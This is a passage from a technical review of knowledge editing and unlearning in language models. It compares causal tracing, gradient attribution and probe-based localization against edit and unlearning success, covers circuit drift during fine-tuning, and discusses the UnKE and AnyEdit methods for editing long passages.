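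In GPT-J, facts with stronger causal tracing effects at layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default, were slightly harder to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others.

They then used regression to predict edit success, measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in edit success that the regression explains. For ROME, the edited layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.948.

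This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves tracing little to explain. The researchers' other experiments deal with this problem better. They thought that tracing might be more useful for a task closer to what it measures, so they tried four variants of the editing task:

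- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when noise corrupted the subject.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the correct answer.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the correct answer.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the correct answer even though noise corrupts the subject, as in a causal trace.

They tested each with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows the method for which tracing added the most to each task:

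| Task | Method | $R^2$ from layer alone | $R^2$ with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a false fact | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Tracing reversal | ROME | 0.294 | 0.310 |
| Fact erasure | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 0.643 | 0.646 |
| Fact amplification | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

For fact amplification, the choice of layer leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so tracing could have explained much more, but it added only about 0.01 to the share explained. Even for fact forcing, the task designed to resemble tracing most closely, it added only 0.032. The results were similar when the researchers tested reworded prompts or side effects on similar subjects. When they repeated the ROME analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should be most informative,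 tracing added only 0.002.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, and that the best place to intervene can be somewhere else. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and ROME works better on average at the last subject token, where tracing also pointed, than at other tokens. But they add that nobody has checked whether tracing predicts the best token for each individual fact.

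Even the averages can be unreliable. In Park and Jo's results, tracing and editing success agreed closely across layers in one diffusion model but not in the other. It therefore seems safer to choose a layer by trying edits at several layers than by relying on a trace.

### Choosing a layer with gradients

Chun and Hur compared integrated gradients with causal tracing in a two-page paper from 2024, *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They computed average scores for each FFN layer of GPT2-XL over 500 prompts. Integrated gradients pointed to the earliest layers, so they edited layer 1 with ROME and layers 1 to 5 with MEMIT. Causal tracing pointed to the middle layers, so they edited layer 17 with ROME and layers 13 to 17 with MEMIT.

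| Editing method and choice of layers | Reliability | Locality | Portability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, integrated gradients | 65.58 | 56.91 | 27.23 | 43.14 |
| ROME, causal tracing | 99.88 | 67.83 | 35.04 | 56.29 |
| MEMIT, integrated gradients | 48.31 | 87.98 | 31.65 | 47.13 |
| MEMIT, causal tracing | 64.35 | 81.89 | 32.12 | 50.95 |

Reliability is the share of edits that work, locality is how well an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and portability is how well it carries over to related questions. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three.

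Tracing did better on reliability with both MEMIT and ROME. The layer chosen by integrated gradients preserved unrelated knowledge better with MEMIT but worse with ROME, so Chun and Hur's conclusion that integrated gradients are better for locality holds only for MEMIT. Even the MEMIT result may be misleading, because fewer than half of those edits worked, and a failed edit tends to leave other answers unchanged. Pan and colleagues mark locality results as invalid for this reason when edit success is low.

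The paper also compares only two locations for each editing method. The tracing layers are the ones that ROME and MEMIT normally use in this model, so the default settings may suit those layers better. A fairer test would edit every layer and check whether attribution or tracing scores predict the results. Adding up a layer's attribution scores also loses the main advantage of integrated gradients, distinguishing between neurons.

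### Removing knowledge without hiding it

Unlearning is harder to verify than editing, because a model that no longer answers "Dublin" may still contain the information and output it when asked in another way. The location of the change could therefore matter more for unlearning than for editing.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish two stages of recalling a fact. In the lookup stage, FFNs add facts about the subject to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components pick out the requested fact and turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that causal tracing, attribution patching and other methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to select extraction components. Changing those components would block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the model.

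To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal states. They chose the FFN layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Probing works only if there are few possible answers, so for a broader set of facts they used path patching, which measures the effect of one component on another. They first found the components that affect the answer directly, then looked for the FFNs that influence the answer through those components.

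They then fine-tuned the chosen components of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, keeping the number of trainable weights the same for most methods. One task was to make the models give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They trained on sentences such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", with other athletes' names, and tested whether the models also gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers beat every other choice by more than 40 percentage points on this test. Output-based localization often did no better than training the whole model.

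Next, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested whether the facts about the other half came back. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Probes also detected the original sport in the early layers of models edited with output-based methods, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%.

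These results suggest that the failures Hase and colleagues found may be specific to certain kinds of localization. However, the evidence is strongest for the athletes, who play only three sports between them. The probe test is also biased toward the lookup layers, because the researchers used probes to choose them. On the broader set of facts, relearning was too difficult whichever components they had edited, so the relearning test couldn't distinguish the methods. Most methods performed about equally well when the task was to replace a whole sport with golf. Still, editing the lookup layers also gave better multiple-choice results on the broader facts, and that test didn't involve probes.

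Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They found that unlearning does not require changing one particular set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues cite this finding and Hase and colleagues' work as evidence that success does not depend causally on targeting the weights that localization selects.

The two findings are compatible. If changing any one of many sets of weights can make a model forget, locating isn't strictly necessary, but some sets can still work less well than others. The experiments with known storage locations fit this reading. Giving an unlearning method the correct weights made forgotten email addresses harder to recover, but an ordinary method did equally well on phone numbers.

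Neither side has shown much about gradient attribution at the level of neurons. Guo and colleagues tested attribution patching only on the weight matrices of attention heads and whole FFNs. According to *SIMU* (2025), Wu and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to find neurons that store data a model should forget. Most such experiments used models like BERT, and *SIMU* notes that it is largely unknown whether the approach transfers to models that generate text from left to right.

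### Locations that move during training

Any method that locates first and trains afterwards assumes that the important components stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and finding the circuit for a task again at many points along the way. They measured how far it had moved by

$$\text{CD} = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{ij}(\theta) - I_{ij}(\theta') \right|$$

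where $I_{ij}$ is the causal effect of the connection between weight matrices $i$ and $j$, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's weights at two points in training.

Circuits moved substantially even for tasks that the models had already mastered. A method that allows changes only in the components located at the start may therefore freeze others that the model would otherwise have started to use.

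The problem seems smaller for factual knowledge. Attention components moved much more than FFN components, and tasks that depend mainly on knowledge were more stable than those that depend on a skill. The researchers suggest that locating before editing appears to work largely because people have applied it to knowledge in FFNs. This is a warning against using the approach for other behaviours, but fairly reassuring for editing facts.

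The measurement provides limited evidence about neurons for two reasons. Each component is a whole weight matrix, so a fact could move between thousands of neurons in the same FFN without changing the circuit. Circuits found from different samples of the same task also differ somewhat, so part of the measured distance may be noise. The researchers used these differences between samples to judge how well a model had mastered a task, and found that the FFN parts were more consistent across samples than the attention parts.

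### Editing long passages

ROME can in principle insert an answer of any length into a model, because its search for $v_*$ can use the summed log probability of the whole answer. But a single vector at a single token has to influence every later prediction. Small errors also add up. An edited model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.99 reproduces a 60-token passage without a mistake only about 55% of the time.

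There is also the question of which token to edit, since an explanation of the Moon's phases has no single subject. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed UnKE for such passages in *Everything is Editable*. It differs from ROME in two ways:

- It edits at the last token of the question, where the model has already read all of it, so there is no need to find a subject.
- It trains a whole transformer layer, including attention, instead of solving for a change to one FFN matrix.

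UnKE first finds an internal state at that last token that makes the model produce the new passage. It then trains the layer to generate this state from the question, while keeping the layer's outputs on other text close to the originals. The researchers report that UnKE clearly outperforms ROME and MEMIT on UnKEBench, their own benchmark of free-form passages. The benchmark also includes reworded questions and questions about details, which helps distinguish a usable edit from one that only lets the model recite the passage.

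UnKE still has to put the whole passage into one state. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) address this in *AnyEdit* by splitting the passage into consecutive chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$. The log probability of the passage splits in the same way:

$$\log P(Y \mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(Y_k \mid q, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

Each term needs only enough information to produce one chunk, given the question and the text so far. AnyEdit therefore edits the state at the token just before each chunk, so that the end of one chunk leads to the next. It can make each edit with an existing method such as MEMIT or UnKE. The researchers report that AnyEdit improved on strong baselines by an average of 21.5% across UnKEBench and two other datasets, one of which they built to include varied formats.

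Neither method runs a causal trace or computes neuron attributions for the passage it edits. Both use layers chosen in advance, and they improve on ROME mainly by changing which tokens they edit and how much text each edit has to produce. Their success therefore isn't evidence that locating neurons helps with long answers. To test that, researchers would need to edit the same passages through neurons chosen by attribution and through an equal number of random neurons in the same layers, then compare what the model writes. QRNCA's experiments, which flipped at most a quarter of multiple-choice answers, did not include such a test.
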